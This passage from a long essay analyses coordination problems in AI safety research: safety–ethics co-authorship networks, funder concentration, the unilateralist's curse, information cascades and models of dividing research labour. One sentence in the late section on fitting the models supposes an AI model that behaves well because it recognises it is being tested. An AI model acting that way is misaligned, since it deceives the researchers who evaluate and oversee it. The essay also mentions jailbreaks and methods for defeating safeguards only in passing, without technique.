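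The path lengths also make the two communities look less separate. Within five steps, 16.9 per cent of safety–ethics pairs are connected, compared with 21.5 per cent when the labels are assigned at random. But only 15.0 per cent of ethics pairs are connected within five steps, compared with 23.6 per cent of safety pairs, so an ethics researcher is slightly more likely to be that close to a randomly chosen safety researcher than to another ethics researcher. Ethics research may be more a set of small, scattered communities than a single one. By seven steps, the overall difference between same-side and opposite-side pairs is too small to distinguish from chance.

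### Do a few people hold the two communities together?

According to the paper's abstract, 5 per cent of papers are responsible for more than 85 per cent of the bridging connections, but the results give that figure for authors. The 5 per cent of authors with the most links lie on 88.1 per cent of the shortest paths between safety and ethics. This concentration is less alarming when compared with that in the chance networks.

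| Best-connected authors removed | Real network | Labels shuffled | Links randomised |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| 100 | 81.8% | 77.5% | 44.2% |
| 200 | 50.8% | 47.5% | 18.3% |

The table shows the share of paths between the communities that run through the top 5 per cent of authors. The share is 1.7 percentage points lower when the labels are shuffled, a difference that is statistically significant but tiny. Almost any two groups of this size in the same network would therefore depend on the same few people.

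Roytburg and Miller also report that the top 1 per cent of authors carry 58 per cent of the paths, and that this share falls to zero when the 100 best-connected people are removed. They call the network extremely fragile. But the share also falls to zero in both kinds of chance network, probably because 1 per cent of 4,564 authors is only 46 people, and removing 100 takes out all of them.

Homophily, which is better evidence here, rises from 83.1 to 85.8 per cent when the top 100 authors are excluded, and to 90.7 per cent when the top 400 are. Well-connected people seem to account for more than their share of the work across the divide, and this dependence on brokers is common in small fields.

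### Shared problems, separate papers

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* looks at what the two communities write about rather than whom they write with. Its revised version covers 3,555 papers. The ethics papers are all those from two conferences since 2018. The safety papers come largely from the websites of labs and institutes, and include preprints that Roytburg and Miller left out.

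The AI safety and AI ethics communities both worry about opaque models, irreproducible results, inflated benchmarks and weak governance. Their papers have also become more similar in wording over the years, mainly because safety papers have moved towards ethics, although AI writing tools may simply be making everyone sound the same.

Most of the papers, 95.4 per cent, do not engage with the other field. Of the 163 that do, 72 acknowledge it but keep to their own agenda, 59 look for common ground and 32 attack it. A language model sorted the papers, and its labels agreed reasonably well with a human check of 272 of them. The lack of engagement need not indicate hostility, since a paper on unsafe exploration by robots has no particular reason to discuss hiring discrimination, and most papers in any subject ignore neighbouring subjects.

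AI ethics and AI safety researchers can study the same topic for different purposes. In work on transparency, an ethics researcher may want a bank to tell a rejected applicant what to change before applying again, while a safety researcher may want to find the part of a network that is active when the model deceives someone. Neither result would answer the other researcher's question. On governance, ethics papers are mostly about who is liable when a system does harm, while safety papers are more often about how to keep the system technically reliable.

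Differences in method also keep safety and ethics apart. For *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers from across both fields and interviewed 17 of them about research on human subjects. One interviewee said a purely computational paper costs less than $1,000. Another had designed a $300,000 study of how people work with AI, but lost the grant for it. An engineer who can finish a benchmark in a few months has little reason to join such a study.

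Technical researchers in the survey reported working across disciplines less often than their colleagues in governance and in sociotechnical research, which studies AI together with the people and institutions around it. Some interviewees thought the safety and ethics communities had the same goals, and one had trouble finding the right experts to approach. Most respondents came through a conference for both communities, so the survey probably understates the divide.

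### Why each side keeps its distance

Many ethics researchers fear that talk of catastrophe takes money, talent and attention away from people whom AI is already hurting. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) breaks this "distraction argument" into two steps. First, talk of existential risk would have to increase hype and investment, let technology executives dominate policy debates, help companies steer discussion towards the future, or draw legislators' attention to systems that do not exist yet. Second, those effects would have to reduce efforts to address present harms.

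Swoboda and colleagues found little support for any of this. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment boom, and executives in other industries dominated policy debates without relying on fears of extinction. California's governor vetoed the safety bill SB 1047 but signed bills on deepfakes. The researchers accept that some trade-offs exist. For example, a team worried about bias might spend its time cleaning training data, which does little against a system that escapes control. One of the researchers works at the Future of Life Institute, which wrote the pause letter, but readers can check most of these points independently.

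Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim directly in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In three experiments, 10,800 participants read headlines about catastrophic risks, present harms or the benefits of AI. The headlines about catastrophic risks did not make participants less worried about present harms, which concerned them much more than catastrophic risks throughout.

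This is good evidence about public opinion, but many critics are more concerned about budgets. An article in *Science*, excerpted in 2023 by the Social Science Research Council's *AI safety on whose terms?*, observed that large companies were reportedly investing heavily in safety research while cutting the teams that dealt with harms from current systems. A company can do that whatever the public thinks. The timing does not prove that the cuts paid for the safety research, since a company may cut such teams simply to save money. Publication counts don't show whether money moved from ethics to safety either. Ethics papers slightly outnumber safety papers in Roytburg and Miller's sample, but nobody knows how many there would have been without funders' interest in existential risk.

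Safety researchers also have a complaint, which Roytburg and Miller call the scoping argument. Ethics papers often criticise whole social systems and ask for justice or inclusion, which people who train models can't easily turn into changes to the code. The complaint is fair to some ethics research but not all of it. Fairness researchers have developed exact measures, such as whether a hiring program wrongly rejects qualified applicants at the same rate in every group. Other recommendations are specific and practical but meant for people other than engineers. For example, a city council can decide not to buy facial recognition.

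### Joining up or staying apart

Roytburg and Miller want the two communities to share benchmarks, venues and methods. One of their proposed tests would require a model to resist jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around its safeguards) and treat different groups fairly. They also propose joint conference tracks that require technical and social scientists to write papers together. They suggest that ethics researchers use interpretability tools to audit models for bias, and that safety researchers use ethicists' methods for involving the public in deciding which values a model should follow.

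*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* starts from problems instead, because communities may form around them. It suggests, for example, studying how safeguards interfere with each other. Earlier research had found that some methods for reducing toxic speech biased models against marginalised groups. A safety team that measured only toxicity would have counted these methods as a success, while an ethics researcher who measured only bias might not have known that they caused it. Problems like this seem a better starting point than compulsory co-authorship, because each side needs something the other has. About three-quarters of the 163 papers that engage with the other field already discuss what a test result proves, so that question could be another starting point.

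Some distance between the two communities is probably healthy. *Bridging the Gap* concedes that compromise could dilute useful proposals and that open confrontation can expose unexamined assumptions. The communities also disagree about values, such as how to weigh a small chance of extinction against certain harm to people alive now, and writing papers together won't settle this disagreement.

Collaboration between unequal partners carries a further risk. One of Bo and colleagues' interviewees said that safety groups "have money and presence" even at the conference meant for everyone. Bo and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which researchers add a few human subjects to a technical study to make it look more valid. Working together could also make safety researchers less candid. When a 2023 forum post proposed a political alliance against the AI companies, one reader worried that people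 would stop saying things their new allies might find weird.

### Where governance research went

Neither publication study measures the gap between governance and technical research, because both count governance as part of another category. Roytburg and Miller's ethics keywords include "AI governance" and "AI regulation", so an engineer and a lawyer who wrote about regulating AI chips could appear to bridge safety and ethics even if neither was interested in fairness. *Bridging the Gap* counts governance think tanks as safety, so the same researcher could be classified under ethics in one study and safety in the other.

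Bo and colleagues counted governance separately and found that governance respondents collaborated across disciplines more than technical respondents did. But governance researchers can do this by working with economists and lawyers rather than engineers. Measuring the gap between governance and technical research would require a third label for governance, alongside safety and ethics, and a collection that includes think tank reports and government papers as well as conference proceedings. That collection would still miss informal contact, such as an official phoning a researcher before drafting a rule.

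## Why does a small research field coordinate badly even when its members want to?

Secrecy and conflicting assumptions explain only some of the field's poor coordination. Two nonprofits that share an aim, trust each other and have nothing to hide can still build incompatible tests, or each neglect a problem because it expects the other to work on it.

### Waiting for the other group to switch

Suppose two groups each have their own benchmark for testing whether a model can help with hacking. If both adopt a shared one, each gains 4, because they can compare results and split the upkeep. A group that keeps its own gains 3 whatever the other does. A group that switches alone gains 0, since it has given up its old results and has nobody to compare the new ones with.

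Game theorists call this an assurance game. Both groups do best if both switch, so neither is tempted to cheat. But keeping the old benchmarks is also stable, since neither group wants to switch alone. If a group thinks the other will switch with probability p, switching is worth 4p on average and staying is worth 3, so it should switch only if p is above 3/4. Two groups that each put the other's chance of switching at 70 per cent will therefore both keep their old benchmarks, even if both would prefer a common one.

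Having more groups makes this worse. Suppose the common benchmark is worth switching to only if all ten groups adopt it, and each is 95 per cent likely to do so. The chance that the other nine all switch is 0.95⁹, or 63 per cent, so a group should not switch. Mistaken beliefs about colleagues can also keep groups from switching, and AE Studio's 2024 survey found that alignment researchers misjudged several of their colleagues' views.

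An outsider can sometimes assure groups that others will adopt the same standard. Cybench, a test of models' hacking ability, came from Percy Liang's group at Stanford with funding from Coefficient Giving. The funder's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) describes Cybench as a key part of pre-release model testing and lists it among benchmarks that national AI safety institutes have adopted. Once a government institute uses a benchmark, other groups know they won't be alone in using it. However, Coefficient Giving is describing its own success, and wide use does not prove that a benchmark is good. A field that settles on a poor benchmark will find it hard to replace, because each group will again be unsure whether others will switch.

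A conditional promise can also remove the risk of moving alone. In July 2026 Oliver Habryka announced Lightcone Commons, a scheme in which several evaluators advise several donors. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, offered $10 million on condition that other funders put in another $10 million. In the benchmark game, a promise like this raises the payoff for moving alone from 0 to 3, so a group loses nothing by making it. According to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a directory of donors, contributions from other funders tentatively totaled more than $14 million, and by November Lightcone Commons expected to grant about $45 million in its first round.

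Tallinn is also backing a $5–20 million prize for starting independently supervised inspections between frontier labs, to look for security risks before a model's release. A prize makes going first less risky. If the group that switched alone gained 1.5 instead of 0, it would need only a 60 per cent chance that the other would follow. The sum is small for a frontier lab, but it could pay a nonprofit to organise the inspections.

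### Useful work that is nobody's job

A review of the field's research is what economists call a public good, because it helps people who did nothing to produce it and one person's use leaves no less for others. Writing the entries for the 2025 Shallow Review took about 140 hours. If the review saves each of 600 technical researchers an hour, the field saves far more time than the writing took. But each person who writes it also saves only an hour, so a researcher with a paper to finish has good reason to leave the review to someone else.

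In 2023 the organisers of the Meta Coordination Forum, a meeting for people who run effective altruist organisations, asked 54 AI safety experts what infrastructure the field lacked, and 19 replied. Justen, Base and Li, who ran the survey, report that respondents asked for a journal or a better Alignment Forum, conferences, courses, plain explanations of the risks, office space and more capacity for evaluations. Asked what was going badly, respondents mentioned unhelpful research and the lack of any framework for assessing plans to align AI, and at least one thought there was too much funding.

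The list is a brainstorm by respondents who filled in the survey quickly and did not rate one another's suggestions. Justen and colleagues warn that the sample reflects whom experienced staff at the Centre for Effective Altruism happened to know. The list is still a fair record of what some insiders thought the field lacked in 2023.

Donors have since paid for much of it. Evaluators now use Cybench and LAB-Bench, a biology counterpart. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that already existed in 2023, had taught more than 4,500 people by October 2025 and is building a campus in San Francisco for more than 200. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* announced commitments made in 2025 for the nonprofit's research and field-building, including its alignment workshops. Publishing seems to have lagged, since researchers in technical AI governance were still asking for a consistent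 venue in 2026.

Maintaining a directory or database is harder to arrange than launching one, because it loses value as soon as people stop correcting it. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), the first version of Manifund's directory, was compiled by someone who admitted to knowing little about the funding landscape beforehand, and it left out the Astralis Foundation, which plans to raise about $100 million this year. By 1 November the directory included Astralis, the estimate of Longview Philanthropy's giving in 2026 had fallen from $350 million to $200 million, and the estimate for Lightcone Commons had more than doubled. AISafety.com also keeps a funding database, so even the directories partly duplicate each other.

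Funders neglect public goods too. Writing up why a grant failed helps other funders more than the funder that made the grant. The Long-Term Future Fund, which made small grants to researchers and closed in August 2026, published no narrative report on its grants after the one covering the period up to March 2024.

### When any one group can act for everyone

Imagine that ten groups independently discover a way to get round the safeguards on several models. Publishing it would do more harm than good, but this is hard to judge, and each group has a 10 per cent chance of concluding the opposite. The chance that all ten keep quiet is 0.9¹⁰, or 35 per cent. The chance that at least one publishes, which is enough to cause the harm, is therefore about 65 per cent.

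*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) named this problem. The most optimistic group makes the decision for everyone, much as the bidder who most overestimates a painting's value wins the auction. This happens even though nobody in the example is selfish or reckless and the groups are, on average, neither too optimistic nor too pessimistic. Similarly, if more labs discover the cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding, the most optimistic lab could disclose them.

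In the paper's model, each group's estimate is the true value of acting plus a random error. If the true value is −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, a single group wrongly goes ahead 16 per cent of the time. With four groups, at least one wrongly goes ahead about half the time.

A group can allow for this without consulting anyone by asking how good the action would look if every other group had decided against it, because its own decision changes the outcome only in that case. In one worked example, a group on its own should act if its estimate of the action's value is above 0, but each of two groups should wait for an estimate above 0.54, and each of four for an estimate above 1. Applying the rule requires a rough idea of how many others have made the same discovery, which is hard to know when all of them are being discreet.

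The curse also works in reverse. If all ten groups have to sign a joint statement, and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly objecting, a good statement will fail 65 per cent of the time.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which anyone in such a situation should become less willing to act alone. Groups could share their evidence, adjust their estimates as above, or follow a collective decision while privately disagreeing ("comply in action, defy in thought"). A majority vote is one way to make that decision. If six of the ten groups had to approve publication, the harmful method would be published in only about one in 7,000 cases.

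But suppose the ten groups are considering a good, unfashionable research idea, and each has only a 30 per cent chance of seeing its merit. If they act independently, there is a 97 per cent chance that at least one will try it. If they vote, a majority will approve it only about 5 per cent of the time. Majority voting would therefore block most of the good work that only a minority can recognise, even though it also stops nearly every harmful release.

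Bostrom and colleagues concede that conformity might not have worked well in the past, since mavericks began much of what people now regard as progress. A reply on LessWrong, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, notes that an earlier draft even allowed that the principle might have required Galileo to obey the Church. The reply argues that dissenters already risk their funding and promotion, so giving them another reason to defer would mostly slow things down. Bostrom and colleagues partly anticipated this objection, suggesting that the curse may once have offset excessive respect for authority, but that science now rewards originality enough for the curse to matter more.

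In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) offers a better way to tell the cases apart, by asking whether anything will catch the mistake later. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later testing is designed to find such problems. The curse matters most for rare disasters, weakly regulated areas and new technologies, and Armstrong thought future AI combined all three.

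AI safety groups should therefore defer to each other on some decisions but not on others. A misguided research agenda wastes some salaries, and critics can point out its flaws, but a method for defeating safeguards can't be withdrawn once it is published. So the ten groups should consult each other before publishing the method, but none of them should need the others' approval to try an odd idea.

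Who gets a vote also matters. Bostrom and colleagues note that a vote among those able to act leaves out anyone who never acquired the ability because they thought it was a bad idea. If the frontier labs voted on whether to release a dangerous capability, the researchers who had refused to help build it would have no say.

Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), which runs grant rounds for Tallinn and other donors, tried a version of group consultation in 2026. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026), SFC asked nine outside organisations for opinions on 30 to 35 grants whose benefits and harms were disputed. The opinions were advisory, but staff had first described the panel to evaluators as a body that could approve or veto grants. The chief executive, quoted by Manifund, admitted that the year's process caused confusion, backlash and delays,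 and that some applications the evaluators had recommended did not go through. Outsiders cannot tell whether those decisions prevented harm or blocked good projects.

### When agreement is mostly copying

Suppose newcomers choose one after another between two research agendas. Each has a private hunch that is right 60 per cent of the time, and can see what the earlier people chose but not why. The first person follows their hunch, and so does the second. If both choose agenda A, the third should choose it as well, even with a hunch for B, because two hunches outweigh one. Everyone after that is in the same position, so a hundred people may end up working on A because of the first two people's hunches.

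This is an information cascade. The first two people are both wrong 16 per cent of the time and both right 36 per cent of the time. If they disagree, the next person is in the same position as the first. The crowd therefore settles on the worse agenda in 16 out of every 52 cases, or 31 per cent. If 101 people had voted on their hunches without seeing anyone else's choice, the majority would have been wrong about 2 per cent of the time.

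Copying is more tempting in AI safety than in this example because some of the early choosers are famous and many of the newcomers work under them. A fellow with three months to produce a paper has good reason to choose a topic the mentor knows well. This is often sensible, since the fellow probably knows less than the mentor, but it is one reason polls can overstate an agenda's support.

Cascades also weaken the proposed cure for the unilateralist's curse. One reader of the LessWrong reply imagined a population in which 90 per cent take their opinion on a subject from one guru. The guru's view then looks like the will of the majority, and dissenters look like unilateralists even if they reached their view independently of one another. The reader added that agreement should count for more when it comes from people who usually disagree.

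Copying is hard to detect from the outside. The July 2026 post *SFF is very suboptimal*, by an evaluator in that year's Survival and Flourishing Fund round, describes a colleague whose settings gave no value to funding any applicant beyond $1.7 million. The evaluator objected, and the colleague changed the figures. Someone who thought they might be the colleague commented that the original figures had made more sense in context, though they agreed with the post as a whole. The change may have corrected a mistake, but a donor who saw only the final numbers would find the two evaluators in closer agreement and could not tell whether they had reached it independently. Recording each evaluator's view before any discussion would preserve that information with almost no effort.

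### What one large funder can and cannot do

By Manifund's estimates, Coefficient Giving provided about 72 per cent of the AI safety philanthropy listed for 2025 ($409 million of roughly $566 million). Its expected share for 2026 is about 54 per cent ($1 billion of $1.85 billion). The OpenAI Foundation and Longview are the next largest funders, and the three together account for 78 per cent.

These figures are rough because they leave out spending by labs and governments, count some money twice, and include some of Coefficient's 2025 grants for other catastrophic risks. The OpenAI Foundation had not published a list of its AI grants by November. Without the foundation's expected $250 million, Coefficient's share for 2026 would be 62 per cent. The table also understates the role of Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient's main donor, who is also paying for $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing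 Fund's main round. Still, the largest funder's share seems to be falling, even as its giving more than doubles.

A dominant funder can solve several of the problems above. It sees plans from across the field, so it can spot a gap or introduce two groups that are about to do the same work. It can also pay for reviews and benchmarks because it cares about the whole field's results. In an interview reported by TNW, Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, makes the related argument that building guardrails is "a really natural role for philanthropy" because governments move more slowly.

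Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) describes this role in practice. If its staff think an organisation should exist and it doesn't, they "consider it part of our jobs to help create it". They recently approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research group led by Geoffrey Irving, and $10 million for an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. They approved the $10 million 12 days after the first conversation. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides its main investigator.

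Grantmaking by several independent evaluators can be much slower. *SFF is very suboptimal* describes a five-month wait between the application deadline and a decision, poor division of labour among evaluators, and little ability to coordinate with other funders. The fund's managers replied that evaluators did divide up the applications for closer study, and that faster grants were available in the meantime. The evaluator also credited the system with letting people with different perspectives each fund what they thought best, which a single funder can't easily do.

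One argument against concentrated funding is that people may drop an idea without applying if they expect the main funder to dislike it. Lewars (2026), in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, recalls strategy meetings at which people asked, "what will Coefficient Giving think of that?" Ideas dropped this way don't appear in any list of rejected grants. Lewars advises donors and runs a fund, and acknowledges a conflict of interest in arguing for more funders.

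Coefficient Giving's own account supports part of the criticism. Coefficient admits that it was slow to act on its view that advances in AI were making technical safety research more valuable, and it was glad that a smaller fund, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, had already been funding such research. Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's foundation, also declines to fund some work that Coefficient's staff admire, including some by conservative policy groups. In *lukeprog’s quick takes*, lukeprog responded to complaints about this by saying that the boundaries were fuzzy and that the staff regularly recommended such groups to other donors.

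Coefficient also estimates that it can typically point outside donors to projects two to five times as cost-effective as the last ones Good Ventures funds. This estimate comes from an appeal for donors, so it deserves some caution. But if it is even roughly right, the dominant funder is knowingly leaving a good deal of valuable work unfunded.

New donors may rely on the same advisers as existing ones. Coefficient Giving directed over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures in 2025, across all its causes, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*. Those donors rely on the same staff who advise Good Ventures. Some advisers also serve more than one funder. JueYan Zhang, who runs the Tactical Opportunities Fund almost alone, also advises Schmidt Sciences' AI safety programme. Lowe Lundin heads the Transformative AI Fund and evaluates grants for Lightcone Commons.

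Brokers like these can stop two funders from unknowingly paying for the same project, but they are hard to replace, as the co-authorship records also suggested. The leader of Schmidt Sciences' programme left for the OpenAI Foundation in July 2026. By 1 November, Schmidt Sciences had named no successor and announced no awards from its three calls for AI safety proposals that year, although decisions on two of the calls were due in the summer. The delay may have had other causes.

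More funders would also bring back the unilateralist's curse, as Lewars recognises, because a harmful project needs only one backer. Lewars expects fewer than fifteen funders of comparable size and considers that number manageable, but a limit of fifteen would not give much protection. If each funder has an independent 10 per cent chance of misjudging a harmful project and funding it, the chance that at least one does so rises from 10 per cent with one funder to 41 per cent with five and 79 per cent with fifteen.

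Lewars's other answer, that the funders could compare their assessments, is stronger. They would not need to do this for every grant. A funder could back an unpopular interpretability project without asking anyone, but consult the others about a project that might spread dangerous knowledge, and hold off if most of them had independently judged it harmful.

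## When does a field do better with less coordination?

In models built by philosophers of science, a research community can become less likely to reach the right answer when everyone works on its most promising agenda, or when everyone hears about every result straight away. A field might adopt these practices to end duplication and neglect.

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagined chemists trying to find the structure of an important molecule. They can study X-ray photographs, or guess and build models. Everyone agrees that X-rays give any one chemist the better chance, so every chemist uses X-rays. "They are still working on the problem," Kitcher adds, because only model-building would have solved it. Each chemist chose sensibly, but the community would have done better if a few had used the less promising method.

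Kitcher's historical example is continental drift. In the 1920s and 1930s, calculations seemed to show that no force could move a continent. A few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing the theory. Kitcher thinks geology was better off for having them, even if the evidence of the time was against their theory.

Kitcher's argument is against uniformity, not against coordination, since people can also coordinate by deliberately splitting up.

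### Ten researchers and two agendas

Suppose ten researchers choose between agendas A and B, which succeed or fail independently. If n people work on an agenda, its probability of success is 0.6(1 − 0.5ⁿ) for A and 0.3(1 − 0.5ⁿ) for B. Each extra person halves the gap between an agenda's chance of success and its upper limit, which is 60 per cent for A and 30 per cent for B.

| People on A and B | A succeeds | B succeeds | At least one succeeds | Credit per person on A | Credit per person on B |
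|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 59.9% | 0% | 59.9% | 6.0 | – |
| 9 and 1 | 59.9% | 15.0% | 65.9% | 6.7 | 15.0 |
| 8 and 2 | 59.8% | 22.5% | 68.8% | 7.5 | 11.3 |
| 7 and 3 | 59.5% | 26.3% | 70.2% | 8.5 | 8.8 |
| 6 and 4 | 59.1% | 28.1% | 70.6% | 9.8 | 7.0 |
| 5 and 5 | 58.1% | 29.1% | 70.3% | 11.6 | 5.8 |

The tenth person on A adds only 0.06 of a percentage point to its chance of success. If that person works alone on B instead, B has a 15 per cent chance, and the group's chance of at least one success rises from 60 to 66 per cent. The best split is six people on A and four on B, which gives the group a chance of about 71 per cent.

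Whether researchers should split up depends partly on how many there are. Two should both choose method A, which gives them a 45 per cent chance of success, against 40.5 per cent if they separate. With three, one should take B. Kitcher found more generally that dividing the work is better when there are many people, when a method makes good progress with only a few of them, and when the methods' prospects are not too far apart.

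If people want credit, some will choose B without being assigned to it. Kitcher imagined a second community of chemists who care only about winning a prize. If a method succeeds, everyone using it has an equal chance of winning, so a person's expected credit is the method's chance of success divided by the number of people using it. The last two columns of the table show this in percentage points. With eight people on A and two on B, someone on A expects 7.5 and would expect 8.8 after moving to B. At six–four, someone on B expects 7.0 and would expect 8.5 after moving to A. At seven–three nobody gains by moving, so the group settles there. Its chance of success is then about 70 per cent, less than half a percentage point below the best possible.

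Selfish researchers can still get stuck on method A if method B has no chance of success with fewer than three people. None of them will switch alone, even though three who switched together would each do better. Kitcher's solution is for the head of a laboratory to move a whole group at once.

### Why science rewards whoever is first

Scientists give most of the credit for a discovery to whoever made it first, even if someone else worked as hard and finished a week later. Strevens defended this custom, the priority rule, in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003). A second discovery of the same thing usually adds little for society, so rewarding only the first encourages people to work where they are likely to add something.

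Other rewards might work less well in the example of the ten researchers. If everyone on a successful agenda received full credit, however crowded it was, each person would have a nearly 60 per cent chance of credit on A and at most a 30 per cent chance on B, so all ten would choose A. Sharing credit makes a less promising agenda attractive when it is less crowded.

The seven–three split assumes a mild version of the priority rule, in which people on B keep their credit even if A also succeeds. Under a strict version, the slower agenda would earn no credit. If a coin toss decided which was first when both succeeded, the group would settle at eight–two, with a 69 per cent chance of success. This is a little worse than seven–three but much better than having everyone on A.

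Real rewards seem closer to the mild version. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied 1,611 races in structural biology, in which separate teams had worked out the structure of the same molecule before either published. The losing paper received 21 per cent fewer citations than it would have if it had won, and 44 per cent of the pair's total.

Reputation also affected the reward. A well-known laboratory that beat an obscure one received 65 per cent of the citations, compared with only 46 per cent for an obscure laboratory that beat a well-known one. In *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery* (2021), Rubin and Schneider explain how this can happen without anyone being unfair. People credit whoever they have heard of, and news travels through personal networks. James Sakoda published a checkerboard model of segregation before Thomas Schelling,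 but social scientists call it the Schelling model. In Rubin and Schneider's model, unequal networks can push researchers away from the best division of labour, because an outsider has less reason to try B if an insider is likely to get the credit. Strevens later also examined failures of the rule, in *Herding and the quest for credit* (2013).

### When hearing less helps

Kitcher assumed that his chemists know how promising each method is. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), Zollman asked what happens when researchers have to find this out by trying the methods.

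Four medical researchers are comparing a new treatment with an old one that they know well. They put the chance that the new one is better at 33, 49, 51 and 66 per cent. Each works on the treatment they think is better, so only the last two test the new one. The new treatment really is better, but each of them gets a disappointing result, which is 40 per cent likely if the treatment is better and 60 per cent likely if it is worse.

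If all four researchers share these results, their estimates fall to 18, 30, 32 and 46 per cent. Nobody now prefers the new treatment, so nobody tests it again, and further work on the old one can't reveal the mistake. This bad luck happens 16 per cent of the time. Had the most optimistic researcher seen only their own result, they would have estimated 56 per cent and run another trial.

Zollman simulated larger groups. In each round, every researcher tries the treatment they currently think is better, sees their own results and those of the people they are connected to, and updates their estimate using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. The simulation stops when everyone has gone back to the old treatment, or when everyone is more than 99.99 per cent sure that the new one is better.

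In the first network, the researchers form a ring and each hears from two neighbours. In the second, one member of the ring is also connected to everybody. In the third, everyone hears from everyone. Over 10,000 runs for each group size, researchers in the ring found the better treatment most often and those in the fully connected group least often. But the fully connected group was much faster when it succeeded.

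Zollman then tried every possible network of three to six people, and again found that fewer connections generally meant slower but more reliable learning. In the fully connected group of six, a disappointing round made four times as many people change treatment as in the most reliable network. With fewer connections, a run of bad results for the better treatment reaches fewer people, so someone is still testing it when its results improve. Good results also spread more slowly, so these groups take longer to learn.

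In a 2010 version of the model, researchers could hold a wider range of beliefs about both methods, and the result was much the same. That version also suggested that starting with strong opinions that are hard to shift can protect a good idea from early bad luck. In both cases the group benefits from what philosophers call transient diversity, in which people disagree long enough to test the alternatives and then come to agree.

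### A small effect, except on hard problems

Zollman's simulations used treatments that were very hard to tell apart, with success rates of 50 and 50.1 per cent. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran the comparison between the ring and the fully connected group with 4 to 100 people, larger gaps between success rates and different amounts of data in each round.

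The ring's advantage mostly disappeared. With ten people each running 1,000 trials per round, the ring's advantage was less than 2 percentage points when the better treatment worked 51 per cent of the time, and zero at 52.5 per cent. With 100 people and Zollman's original treatments, the fully connected group was right 99.12 per cent of the time and the ring 100 per cent, but the connected group took 20 rounds on average and the ring took 1,977.

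Fewer connections helped only when a small group with little data compared two nearly equal options. Rosenstock and colleagues point out that it is odd to tell people who are short of data to look at less of it. They suggest that researchers share everything, but that either some keep testing an idea after it starts to look worse, or everyone requires more data before dropping it. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving*, a review of research on groups, likewise treats sparse networks as one of many ways to keep several solutions under consideration, along with individual inertia.

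The effect can reverse. In a related model, people who often tried the option they thought worse did better when fully connected. Connected groups also did better than less connected ones when some members were only trying to persuade the others. The original effect may still occur, and Rosenstock and colleagues mention two experiments with human subjects that found some evidence of something similar. But these findings make it unwise to recommend that a real field communicate less.

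### How well the models fit AI safety

Some of the assumptions fit AI safety. Researchers usually choose their own projects, care about credit and learn little about an agenda that nobody is pursuing. Many agendas have only a handful of people, so one discouraging paper could lead them all to quit, as in Zollman's small groups. And if newcomers copy famous researchers in an information cascade, the field may lose diversity long before the evidence justifies it.

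The assumption that people can recognise success fits AI safety even less well. Kitcher's chemists can tell whether a proposed structure is correct. If safety researchers could not tell which of A and B had worked, and relied on A because it had always looked better, the four people on B would have contributed nothing. The six–four split would then have a 59 per cent chance of success instead of 71. Credit would go to whichever agenda looked successful, which might just be the one that produced the most papers.

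Zollman's researchers also face a different kind of error, because they are misled by chance results, which more trials will correct. An AI model that behaves well because it recognises a test can mislead every researcher in the same direction, however many times they repeat the test. Keeping researchers apart doesn't solve this problem, but having them use different kinds of test might.

Labs can avoid part of the recognition problem by using several safeguards on the same model, because nobody then needs to know which one is working. This makes diversity more valuable, provided the safeguards fail for different reasons. Suppose A and B both depend on future AI resembling today's language models, which has an 80 per cent chance of happening. Even if each one's chance of success stays the same, they are now more likely to fail together, and the six–four split gives 66 per cent instead of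 71. Having many agendas may therefore offer less protection than their number suggests.

Kitcher's methods are substitutes, since one success is enough. Some safety agendas are complements, which work only together, such as a device for verifying how countries use their chips and the agreement it would enforce. If A and B must both succeed, putting everyone on A gives no chance of success. The best split is five people on each, which still gives only a 17 per cent chance. Letting people choose for themselves is riskier with complements, because neglecting one agenda makes the work on the other useless.

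Secrecy also undermines the argument for free choice. Kitcher's prize-seekers spread out because they know where everyone else is working. Without that knowledge, each might compare the chance of success when working alone on A (30 per cent) with the chance when working alone on B (15 per cent), and all ten would then choose A.

Zollman's results don't justify this kind of secrecy. Information still spreads through a sparse network, though slowly, whereas a result that never leaves a lab can't help anyone else correct a mistake. Zollman recommends limiting information only "without making the network disconnected".

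Structural biology, which Hill and Stein call a secretive field, gives some idea of how much duplication secrecy causes. They found that about 5 per cent of projects ended in a race between teams that had both finished the work. Most losing teams were taken by surprise. The figure leaves out teams that gave up earlier, so total duplication was higher. Duplication could be higher in AI safety because labs never publish some of their work, or lower because the questions are more open-ended than the shape of a protein.

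Finally, AI safety may not have long. A network that is slow but almost certain to be right eventually is of little use if labs must decide next year which safeguards to rely on. A deadline also changes the best split of researchers between A and B. If B is a theoretical agenda that needs ten years and the field has three, its chance of success in time may be close to zero, and more of its people should move to A. But researchers disagree widely about how long they have, and a field that moved everyone to quick projects would have no longer-term research to draw on if it turned out to have more time.

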